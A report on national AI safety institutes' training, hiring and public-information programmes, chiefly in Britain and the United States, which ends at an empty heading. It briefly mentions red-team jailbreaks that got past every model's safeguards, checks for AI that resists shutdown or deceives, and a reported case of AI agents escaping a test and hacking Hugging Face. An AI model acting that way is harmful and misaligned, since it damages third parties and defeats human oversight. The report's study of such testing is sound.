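# Capacity building and public awareness by national AI safety institutes: the programmes and what they have achieved

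## What AI safety institutes are, and why training and public information became part of their work

An AI safety institute is a government or government-backed body that studies and tests advanced AI for risks. Its staff work mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They check, for example, whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack, or whether users can write prompts that bypass its safeguards. Some institutes no longer have "safety" in their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later that year.

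Many governments now want AI safety institutes to do more than run tests. Some want them to build capacity, which means using hiring, training, tools and exercises to make officials, regulators and other institutions better able to understand, test and govern AI. Some also want them to raise public awareness by telling people outside government what AI can do, where it fails and how to use it safely. Both tasks played little part in the institutes' original design.

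### From Bletchley to Seoul

Until late 2023, governments learned about the risks of frontier models largely through briefings from the companies that built them, according to *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024). The United Kingdom was the first to start building its own expertise. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the institute model to a "Foundation Model Taskforce" that the British government announced in April 2023. The taskforce changed its name in September and became the AI Safety Institute in November, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Companies at the summit committed to independent testing of their latest models. The United States announced its own institute that month, and Japan followed in February 2024.

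At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to support such institutes and link them in what became the International Network. The statement set few requirements and described the institutes' role as "AI safety research, testing, and/or developing guidance" (quoted in Pralle, Frei and colleagues, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, 2026). Germany signed it but did not decide to establish an institute until 8 June 2026.

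As of autumn 2026, eleven countries and the European Union have an AI safety institute or equivalent body: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU, through its AI Office. This list comes from *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026), with Germany's new body added. Sources differ on which bodies to include. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts a Swiss body and omits Kenya, although Kenya belongs to the International Network. Italy signed in Seoul but appears on neither list.

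### Three functions, and what they left out

Araujo and colleagues studied what the early institutes had in common. They treated the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave", compared them with four similar organisations elsewhere, and sorted the three institutes' priorities and publications into the core functions of research, standards and cooperation. The research was mostly technical and empirical work on how to measure and reduce the risks of AI systems. The standards work consisted of guidelines and test procedures for industry and government. Cooperation meant connecting governments, companies and researchers, for instance through summits or a shared scientific report. Safety evaluations, which test what a model can do, were part of all three functions.

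Training for officials and information for the public were not among the three functions. The closest were the British institute's aim to "inform policymakers" about the risks of advanced systems and the American institute's aim to "disseminate the practices of AI safety". Both concern passing on what the testers had learned, which is much less than a training programme. The study is limited evidence here because it covers three young institutes and relies on what they had published by the autumn of 2024. An institute may well have briefed colleagues without listing it as a priority. *AI Safety Institutes* (Variengien and Martinet, 2024) divides the functions slightly differently and makes information exchange, with the public among its recipients, one of its three. But it too uses "capacity building" only for help that one country gives another.

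The institutes' narrow remit may have been deliberate, and Araujo and colleagues thought it an advantage because a small body of specialists without general responsibility for AI could hire well and move fast. They also saw that if every new institute ran the same general tests on the same models, each would add less than the one before, and that countries outside the frontier of AI development might want something else entirely from an institute.

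Training and public information did broadly become part of the institutes' work, though unevenly. India gave its institute a written mandate to train officials and raise awareness. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, a 2025 proposal, called for a continental institute whose main tasks would include capacity building, research and testing. The German government's plans for its institute include a structured transfer of security-relevant findings to business and civil society, which Pralle and colleagues contrast with the narrower wording from Seoul. Canada's national strategy, launched in June 2026, instead gives the safety institute more capacity for evaluations and puts AI training for the public into a separate programme (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026).

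One likely reason for the wider mandates is that the institutes have little power. Schwab and colleagues examined eleven jurisdictions with an evaluation body and found only one, the EU's AI Office, that can act on what it finds. The others cannot order changes to a model even if they find it dangerous. Wählisch warns that the German institute, without a formal route from evaluation to action, could produce "technically impressive research that leads to zero changes". Such institutes depend on developers, regulators, ministers and users to act, and those people first have to understand what the testers found.

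Governments were also short of skilled staff, because they had set up the offices faster than they had filled them with people who could do the work. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information to assess how ready 24 countries were to deal with frontier AI. It found that most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical safety and evaluation.

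### Three audiences

Training and information can be for the institute's own staff, the rest of government, or the public. The problem differs in each case, and so does the way the work is supposed to reduce harm.

An AI safety institute struggles to recruit staff because few people can test a frontier model, and companies pay them more than a ministry can. The institute is meant to hire or train experts who design tests that the developer has not run or has no reason to publish. If the tests expose a weakness, the developer should then repair it before criminals exploit it or it causes an accident. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the British institute with drawing top technical talent into government despite the lower pay, and with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. They also point out that the institute has no legal power to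 make a company hand over a model, so its experts may have nothing to test. Wählisch notes that it also cannot require the company to strengthen its safeguards after testing.

Elsewhere in government, the difficulty is that officials buy, regulate and use AI systems that they cannot judge. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute says its research is meant to help governments understand the dangers of advanced AI and respond to them. Schwab and colleagues give the example of New South Wales, where state agencies must use an assessment framework to check whether an AI system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows signs of deception. An official who has never seen such a test can hardly answer these questions, even if they can fill in the form. Training is meant to teach officials what the risk looks like, so that they can recognise it in a contract or a supplier's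 test report. They can then ask for better evidence or refuse the system, which keeps a bad system out of a public service. Each step can fail even when the earlier ones succeed. For example, an official may recognise the problem but lack the authority to stop the purchase or the budget for a safer product.

Members of the public mostly encounter AI as users, and sometimes as targets. Users can follow an AI system's advice when it is wrong (over-reliance) or reject it when it is right (under-reliance). Targets face fraud and impersonation with synthetic voices and images, which the Canadian institute names among the risks it works on. Public awareness work is supposed to reduce both kinds of harm by getting people to understand a message, remember it weeks later when it matters, and act on it, for example by checking an answer or by hanging up and calling the bank. The public is by far the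 largest audience and the one an institute controls least, because an institute cannot require people to remember its advice the way a manager can require staff to use a new test procedure.

### Four levels of evidence

Training and public information depend on a series of steps, so evidence about them can be sorted into four levels, according to the step it covers. Reach is the number of people who enrolled in, attended or saw a programme. Learning means that those people know more, behaviour means that they act differently, and outcome means that there is less harm or that decisions are better.

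Suppose a government offers its officials an online course on using AI systems sensibly, and 1,000 enrol. The course teaches them to check any figure in an AI-written draft before using it in a briefing.

| Level | Question | Result of the invented course |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | How many people took part? | 1,000 enrolled, 700 finished |
| Learning | How many know the material? | 400 pass a test |
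| Behaviour | How many act differently at work? | 50 now check the figures |
| Outcome | Are the briefings more accurate? | Nobody measured it |

In a hypothetical course for 1,000 officials, 700 finish, about 400 pass the test, and about 50 change what they do at work. A press release could still truthfully announce a course for 1,000 officials. The largest loss in this example comes after the test, which is unsurprising. People usually take a test just after being told what they should do, but at work they have to remember it unprompted, when they are busy and have a deadline.

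A bigger course would not necessarily do better. A course that enrolled a fifth as many people, 200, would have more effect if instructors sat with them while they drafted real briefings and 80 of them took up the new habit.

Even the figure of 50 does not establish whether outcomes improved. If the drafts seldom contained mistakes, the extra checking may have taken time and prevented very little. If the course made some officials so suspicious that they rejected correct answers, it replaced over-reliance with under-reliance, and decisions could have got worse.

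Programmes tend to publicise how many people they reach, because enrolments are easy to count and available at once. For example, Friesen reports in *Ottawa puts $13 million into AI literacy* (2026) that the organisers of Canada's National AI Literacy Initiative, the separate public programme mentioned above, hope to reach as many as a million college and university students with free courses, along with over 50,000 schoolteachers. These are targets rather than counts of people already reached. If the programme meets both, its $13 million budget works out at about $12 a person, which may pay for an online lesson but is unlikely to cover a study of how the students use AI a year later.

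### Compared with what?

Counting people who act differently does not explain why they do. To show an effect, evaluators usually measure people before and after a programme and credit the programme with the difference. This works tolerably well when little else is going on, but AI models change within months, employers introduce new tools and rules, newspapers report failures, and people learn from their own mistakes.

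The remedy is a comparison group of similar people who did not take part. Researchers measure both groups at the same times and in the same way. In the invented course, 50 of 1,000 officials began routinely checking figures. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 similar officials who never saw the course also began doing so during the same months, perhaps after an embarrassing error in another department. The course then accounts for about 20 of the 50 officials.

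A before-and-after comparison can also understate a course's effect. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 participants checked their figures before the course and 200 do so six months later. The course appears to have achieved nothing. But in the meantime the tools have become more fluent, officials everywhere have grown more trusting, and the number of people who check in the comparison group has fallen from 200 to 120. The course kept about 80 people checking who would otherwise have stopped.

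Figures for outcomes can be misread in the same way. Schwab and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database, a public register of reported harms, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. This 55 percent rise may reflect wider use of AI or more diligent reporting, so the count alone cannot show whether an awareness campaign started in January 2025 prevented incidents or made matters worse.

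A comparison group helps only if its members are similar to the people taking the programme. People who sign up for an AI course are probably keener than their colleagues and more likely to change their habits with or without it. The cleanest solution is a randomised trial, which assigns people to a programme by chance so that researchers can attribute later differences to it. An organiser with 2,000 applicants and 1,000 places can draw lots and let the other applicants take the course the following year. The analysis then has to include all 1,000 people who won a place, even if 300 of them drop out, because comparing only those who finish with everybody else would again compare keener people with less keen ones. Mass campaigns are harder to test this way because a national television advertisement reaches almost everybody. The organisers would have to run it in some regions first and compare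 them with the rest of the country for as long as they can delay showing it there.

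## The United Kingdom: expert staff, training for civil servants and published test results

Britain's AI Security Institute was the first of its kind and is one of the best funded. It offers some courses for officials and some information for the public, though its website lists neither among its main activities. It has added most to the state's expertise by hiring experts.

### Hiring outside the usual rules

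British law requires the civil service to appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, says this is slow for people who can test frontier models, because they are used to starting work about a week after applying. Its paper *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains how it accommodated the institute.

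The same law lets the Commission exempt appointments from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. In 2024 the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, argued that it had an urgent goal and needed skills it could not find elsewhere in government. The Commission responded with a pilot of "class approvals", which let the institute make a small number of appointments of a certain kind. The Commission set conditions on the type of role and on how the institute chose people, including technical and behavioural interviews, and monitored whether the institute kept to them. It was satisfied with the institute's reporting and expanded the pilot to let the department make more such appointments. The Commission also publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts.

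The Commission calls the pilot a success and has since extended the approach to other organisations. However, it helped design the scheme, and it does not say how many people the institute hired this way, how long hiring now takes or how many candidates still chose to work for a company. Even so, the extension may be one of the institute's more lasting effects on the state, since other bodies can use the procedure to hire specialists in fields other than AI testing.

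The AI Security Institute has sped up its hiring, but it still pays less than AI companies. Staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many have turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article reprinted by the Malaysian newspaper The Star in 2026. That maximum is high by civil service standards. The institute's *Director AISI*, a job advertisement from June 2026, offered £100,000 to £162,500 for running the whole organisation, and its *Strategy Lead* advertisement offered £54,415. A technical specialist can therefore earn about as much as the director and more than two and a half times as much as a colleague who plans the institute's strategy.

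With this mix of speed, pay and public purpose, the institute had recruited more than 100 technical staff by 2026. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) gives this figure and records an allocation of £240 million for the institute over four years.

The institute publishes the size of its technical team but not the number who leave, so it is less clear how long these people stay. The hiring route may encourage turnover. Stuart (2024), then head of the Civil Service Commission, told departments in a letter that appointments made as exceptions to open competition initially run for up to two years. If the institute had 100 specialists who each stayed for two years, it would have to hire 50 a year to keep its numbers steady, or 25 a year if they stayed for four.

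The institute's leadership has changed quickly. Adam Beaumont, who came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in May 2026, and Henry de Zoete was director by September. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Leung, the chief technology officer, became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce that month. Her move may have helped spread expertise by bringing a technical specialist closer to ministers.

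The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas. Applicants for other posts must meet the civil service's nationality rules, and vetting requirements vary by role. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at the institute, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that security clearance takes a long time and can prevent experts who have not lived in Britain for long from sharing what they know in classified settings. A foreign specialist who finds a weakness in a model might have to let a colleague explain it to the intelligence agencies. Wallich adds that rigid promotion structures frustrate staff, and that well-meant practices such as hiding applicants' names can make rare technical talent harder to spot.

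### Courses for civil servants

At the institute, Wallich and a colleague also developed training for civil servants, which has reached over 400 people, according to one of its developers. GovInsider cites it as an example of courses that give officials a basic understanding of what frontier models can do, and Wallich says demand was high. The article does not mention which departments the participants came from, how long the training lasted or whether anyone tested them afterwards, so the figure of 400 measures only reach.

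The British civil service employs a little over half a million people, so the training has reached fewer than one in a thousand. A small course could still improve many important decisions if the 400 include the officials who draft AI policy, buy the largest systems and brief ministers in an emergency, but it probably changed little if most of them already followed AI closely. A breakdown by department and job would show who took part and would be easy to publish. An institute with about 100 specialists could not train the whole civil service without giving up much of its testing.

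The government leaves training on that scale to others. In June 2025 the department announced a partnership with Google Cloud to modernise old IT systems and train up to 100,000 civil servants, nearly a fifth of the workforce, in digital skills and AI by 2030. But this training has a different purpose. Officials who learn to use AI tools well do not necessarily learn to judge whether a system is safe to buy, and a company that sells such systems has little reason to spend much time on the reasons not to buy one.

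The Government Digital Service, which builds online services for the state, runs a much smaller and more demanding programme, the AI Accelerator. It trains existing staff, such as data analysts and engineers, for technical jobs in AI. In its first year, from March 2025, 49 civil servants from across government completed it in two groups, according to Government Transformation's *Government Digital Service expands public sector AI training programme*. Participants finish with a project, and those in the second group worked on chatbots, machine learning and systems that look up documents before answering. Departments can now pay for groups of their own, and Northern Ireland's statistics agency was the first to do so.

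| Programme | People | What they learn | Evidence reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute training | Over 400 reached | What frontier models can do | Numbers and high demand |
| AI Accelerator | 49 finished | How to build and use AI systems | Final projects and participants' praise |
| Google Cloud partnership | Up to 100,000 planned by 2030 | Digital and AI skills | A target |

The AI Accelerator has the fewest participants but the best evidence of learning, because someone who presents a working project has shown a skill. When a department pays for its own group, that is also better evidence that it values the course than positive comments on a feedback form. Neither the projects nor the payments show what graduates did next. The organisers could find out by measuring what share of graduates moved into technical posts within a year and comparing it with the share among applicants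 who narrowly missed a place.

The training is also aimed more at people who build AI systems than at those who scrutinise them, although the two skills overlap. An analyst who has seen their own chatbot produce a made-up answer will probably be more sceptical at a sales demonstration. The same organisation may later offer training on risk. Its Government AI Security Team, which is separate from the institute, is considering short courses and self-study to help civil servants secure AI systems, according to the UK government's security website.

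Official statistics on civil servants and AI are mostly about how much they use it. In the latest staff survey, 57 percent of the department's employees said that AI tools saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 27 percent across the civil service. This may be good news, as the department reports, but the figure could also rise because officials rely on AI too much and save time by not checking its drafts.

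### Crisis exercises, grants and testing software

*Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that the institute ran several exercises and briefings in 2025 with national security bodies and across government, to help teams plan for new AI capabilities and coordinate faster in a crisis. In exercises of this kind, organisers usually describe an unfolding emergency, and officials have to decide who acts, who informs whom and what to do when information is missing. The method suits the problem well because it can expose gaps that a lecture would not, such as two departments each assuming that the other will call the supplier.

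Beaumont does not say how many exercises there were, who took part or what changed afterwards. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a public list of the state's weak points would help attackers. The institute could still publish the number of recommendations the exercises produced and the number that departments had carried out a year later.

In November 2026 a cyberattack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and the government said that AI tools had probably made it possible. Prime Minister Andy Burnham ordered an expert-led review of the lessons and a rapid check of every department's cyber defences. The attack does not prove that the exercises failed, because the department may never have taken part in one and because rehearsing a response does not keep attackers out. If the reviewers record how quickly each department reacted and whether its staff had taken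 part in an exercise, they could provide the first evidence of whether the exercises help.

Outside government, the institute builds expertise by funding research and giving away its software. It has more than £15 million for grants, and the AI Security Institute's *Grants Manager* advertisement describes building capability across the field as one of the grants' purposes. The funding programmes clearly do not lack interest, since Beaumont reports that they attracted thousands of proposals. If the average grant were £150,000, £15 million would pay for 100 projects, and most applicants would receive nothing. A better measure than the number of proposals would be how many funded researchers were still working on AI safety after the money ran out.

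The AI Security Institute's best-known software is Inspect, a free toolkit for testing AI models. A tester supplies a set of tasks, specifies how the model may attempt them and with which tools, and chooses a scoring method. Inspect then runs the tests and keeps a log, so that another team can repeat them on a different model. Using Inspect saves a new institute or a small company months of programming. The institute has added tools for cyber tests and for experiments on controlling AI systems that misbehave. In June 2026 it released more of its research software as an "Engineering Playbook".

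Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that several other national institutes and independent testers use Inspect, including some in the United States. These organisations chose the British tool when they could have built or bought another, which is evidence of behaviour and so more than the courses can offer. It is harder to say whether their tests improved as a result. A shared toolkit makes results easier to compare, but a mistake in the software can affect many testers at once.

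Cavanaugh and Camilleri go further and describe a British industry that has grown up around the institute and the Bletchley summit, with 12,500 jobs in testing and checking AI and more than £1 billion a year in economic value. Much of this business would probably exist without the institute, since companies have their own reasons to pay for checks on the AI they buy. They are more convincing when they suggest that British firms would spend less on training and could enter the market more cheaply if they could hire people who already know Inspect.

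### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The AI Security Institute's main attempt to inform a wider audience is its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which came out on 18 December 2025 and draws on two years of tests. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists better public understanding, transparency and responsible debate among the reasons for publishing it. The government also promised an accessible summary that would cut through hype and misinformation.

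In the institute's published tests, the best models succeeded at fewer than 9 percent of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in 2023 and around 50 percent in 2025. In 2025 a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time, one that might require a person to have up to ten years of experience. Models could finish hour-long software tasks more than 40 percent of the time, up from below 5 percent two years earlier. They outperformed researchers with doctorates on biology and chemistry knowledge tests, and helped people without training succeed at laboratory work.

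Safeguards improved too. The institute's red team, which tries to make models misbehave, looked for a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. Finding one took minutes with an earlier generation of models and several hours with a later one, about 40 times as long. The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried. The government stressed that these were controlled tests and that the report does not predict the future or assess the risks of AI in everyday use.

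Readers met different findings first, depending on what they read. The report's summary opens with the rapid growth of capabilities. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, puts the improvement in safeguards ahead of the detailed results. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* followed the press release in its headline and opening, with wording close to the government's. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), written for the technology industry, focused on the scope of the tests. Both articles are accurate, but a busy reader of CIR Magazine's could easily conclude that the safety problem was being solved.

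These are also specialist outlets whose readers work in risk management and technology. For the wider public, an annual collection of test results is hard to read and goes out of date quickly. By May 2026 the institute was reporting that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had become much faster at a 32-step attack on a company network, which takes a skilled person about 20 hours. The institute's shorter publications may therefore do more to inform people in time. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but held it back because of its hacking abilities, the institute released test results six days later, and security experts cited them widely. However, the institute shares much of its other research only with certain agencies and companies.

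The government's Public Attitudes to Data and AI tracker regularly asks several thousand adults about their knowledge of AI and their attitudes to it, but it probably could not detect whether the Trends Report improved public understanding. If one adult in a hundred, or more than half a million people, read about the report and every one of them gave a better answer to a survey question as a result, the national figure would rise by one percentage point. Chance alone can easily produce a difference of two points between two random samples of 4,000 people.

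A larger change would be just as hard to interpret, because people could have learned about AI from the news. In July 2026, for example, AI agents from OpenAI escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, so anyone who became better informed about AI agents that summer might have read about them there or in news coverage. A cheaper and much more sensitive method would be to show the report's summary to a random half of survey respondents and then ask everyone the same questions. That would test whether readers learn anything from it, but not how many people read it in ordinary life.

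The department does not set itself such a test. It places the institute under an outcome called "technology you can trust". The only indicator for that outcome in its annual report is the share of adults who recently came across potentially harmful content or behaviour online, which fell from 68 percent in mid-2024 to 66 percent in mid-2025. The indicator covers about 50 kinds of online harm and has almost nothing to do with the institute's work. The department also reports that the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, published the Trends Report, secured access agreements with the major developers and expanded its technical staff. These are all outputs or resources, and none is a measure of the public's understanding of AI.

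### Advice without the power to enforce it

Everything the institute teaches or publishes depends on its access to new models. It lost that access in September 2026, after the White House asked American AI companies to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access returned after 17 days, but conclude that the institute can no longer take it for granted. A long interruption would also damage its work for officials and the public, because its briefings would soon describe models that people had stopped using.

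Members of Parliament have also raised the weakness of relying on voluntary cooperation. After the Hugging Face incident, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the AI minister in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary commitments from companies were still enough. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praised the institute's work as "invaluable" but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The MPs identified ten gaps in British rules, including the lack of a legal right to see models and of a power to stop a release.

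In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would receive binding regulatory functions, and the government replied by emphasising its commitment to scientific research (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Ministers have preferred to leave regulation to existing regulators, who oversee how people use AI in particular sectors.

A reasonable argument for this division is that companies may show unfinished models more willingly to researchers who cannot punish them. The MPs themselves want to protect voluntary cooperation, and the committee acknowledges that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British law. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, says that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and then report back. Safeguards now take longer to break, which is consistent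 with his account, but the companies also had their own reasons to improve them, so it is impossible to say how much of the gain is due to the institute. The argument also holds only while companies cooperate, and it does not cover a company that learns of a serious weakness and releases the model anyway.

Critics also think the institute is too closely tied to testing models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help British testing firms become trusted suppliers and to help set the requirements that government buyers apply to them. This would bring its knowledge to officials who will never attend a briefing on frontier models. It would also require ministers to widen a remit they have recently narrowed. Kyle (2025), then the responsible minister, said the change of name from "safety" to "security" better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks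 and crime. Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves warn against overstretching the technical staff.

Even Parliament has had trouble getting a meeting with the institute. In a September letter to de Zoete, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that the institute had taken almost two months to answer his committee's request for a meeting and had then proposed a date when MPs would be away. The institute gave evidence in October. The delay may have been an administrative slip, but it is also consistent with a small team that many people want to consult at once.

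However, the institute has direct access to the Prime Minister and demonstrably contributed to one important decision. On 29 November 2026, its directors sent him a four-page letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but stressed that this was highly uncertain. They also wrote that no reliable evidence showed that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

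The next day Burnham read a parliamentary committee part of the letter and announced that he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. He also set out four principles for an international agreement: human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. He wants to negotiate the agreement in 2027, when Britain leads the G20 group of major economies. The institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

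In the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham says that the initiative came from the institute and from his conversations with AI companies and other leaders. This is much stronger evidence of influence than a count of briefings, because a decision-maker said what had influenced him and acted on it publicly. But the letter can hardly have produced the whole plan overnight. Burnham had already promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and Byrne told him that the principles echoed much of a report that Byrne's committee had published two weeks before. The letter more likely strengthened a case that several people were already making, and gave the Prime Minister an official scientific source to quote.

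The decision also did not change the institute's position. Burnham asked the companies to be open and offered them the institute's help with independent testing, which they can still decline.

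## The United States: expertise and public reporting under political change

The American institute has had three names and at least four leaders since November 2023. More companies now let it test their models than in its first year, but it has stopped publishing its findings.

### From safety institute to standards center

The Biden administration put the AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST publishes guidance that companies can choose to follow and does not regulate them, and the new institute worked the same way. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from a Washington think tank, sorts the institute's work into research, testing and guidance. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, wanted each to strengthen the others.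 The institute was also a way for the government to have its own technical experts. Its aim of spreading safety practices offered the general public little.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in his first week back in office (Asterisk, *AI policy must fail gracefully*). The institute survived the revocation but was in danger a month later. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the administration was targeting it in mass firings of probationary employees, and that its staff had not been invited to the AI summit in Paris.

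New federal employees usually spend at least a year on probation, when an agency can dismiss them fairly easily. Fortune (2025) pointed out that most of the institute's staff were still on probation because the institute was so new. A rule that would have removed some junior staff from an older agency could therefore have removed most of the institute's staff. The institute ultimately avoided this. According to Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an essay in a policy newsletter, the administration added a paragraph to its memo clarifying that it was not directing agencies to fire probationary staff.

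In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, calls the change more than cosmetic and part of a wider effort to loosen federal oversight. Under the new mandate, the center continues its testing and voluntary guidance. It is also the industry's main government contact for testing, must concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and must assess foreign AI systems. Neither the old mandate nor the new one made the institute responsible for training officials across government or informing the public.

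### What companies, agencies and the public received

The institute's largest project with outsiders was a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies. CSIS lists nine areas in which members were expected to contribute. One was guidance on the skills people need to work with AI, including how to identify risks and test systems. Others covered red-teaming, ways to authenticate digital content, and how people make sense of AI. The consortium was the closest the institute came to a capacity building programme, but the list only describes what members were expected to work on and doesn't show that anyone became more skilled.

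The institute also wrote its own guidance. In July 2024 it published a draft on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models, advising developers to consider possible misuse before building a model and to measure the risk before releasing it. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI and published the results. The center continued to publish evaluations after the change of name. In September 2025, for example, it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek trailed American ones in performance and security.

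In November 2024, the institute set up a task force with other agencies, including the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, to test AI for risks to national security. The arrangement made sense because specialists in language models seldom know much about nuclear weapons, and weapons scientists may never have tested a language model. Officials who design a test together can learn things from each other that would be hard to teach in a course. However, a task force reaches very few officials, and most of them are already experts.

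The institute does not appear to have run a public awareness programme. CSIS mentions none when it describes the institute's functions, and specialists wrote the institute's reports for other specialists. CSIS did think that AI safety institutes could one day play a role for AI models similar to the one the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration plays for cars. The agency crash-tests new cars and awards them up to five stars, so buyers can compare models for free and manufacturers can advertise a good result. Similar ratings for AI models could have reached ordinary users.

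The big advantage of such a rating over a campaign is that people would see it when they choose a product. But a car does not change much after the crash test, whereas a developer can update a model every few weeks. It is also hard to say what the stars would measure, since a model could be excellent at refusing to help with a cyberattack and still give poor medical advice.

### More models to test, fewer results to read

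In 2026 the administration, which had taken "safety" out of the center's name, became more interested in testing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the center had agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, and had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreement with Elon Musk's xAI gave the center access to an important developer that, according to Fortune, had not joined the other large developers when they signed up to help the institute under Biden.

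The public saw less of the center's work, however. In June, officials told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration implemented Trump's latest executive order on AI, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, had still not released it by 10 September.

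Testers can publish their reports and leave out details that would help attackers. The British institute took only six days to publish its results for Mythos.

The center also kept losing its leaders. A director appointed in April 2026 held the post for only days. The successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, became acting director, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In the autumn the center changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The likely reason is an order of 29 September, announced in The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with one the president prefers.

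ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report from 8 November, describes a "tiny" division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. If each employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, the budget would pay for at most 40 people, with nothing left for computing.

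The informal reporting fits an earlier account. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to work under Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. According to the same report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier.

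Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others thought the center could gain prominence and perhaps money. Both could happen. Direct access to the Prime Minister helped the British institute too, but he read part of its warning to a parliamentary committee the next day. As long as the American center publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether its staff are equally frank or whether anyone listens to them.

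The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center, but said in a statement that Trump had established a "Super Intelligence Force", had asked his science and technology advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reported that a new task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. That would put the deadline in early February 2027. These reports could inform the public if the government releases them, but they are unlikely to replace the center's evaluations, which showed how particular models had performed.

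Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. By then OpenAI had also urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) suggests why a company would want a stronger examiner, since selling untrustworthy models without adequate review scares customers away. A favourable result from a government tester is also more useful to a company than its own assurances, as long as customers can read it.

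### Federal expertise beyond the center

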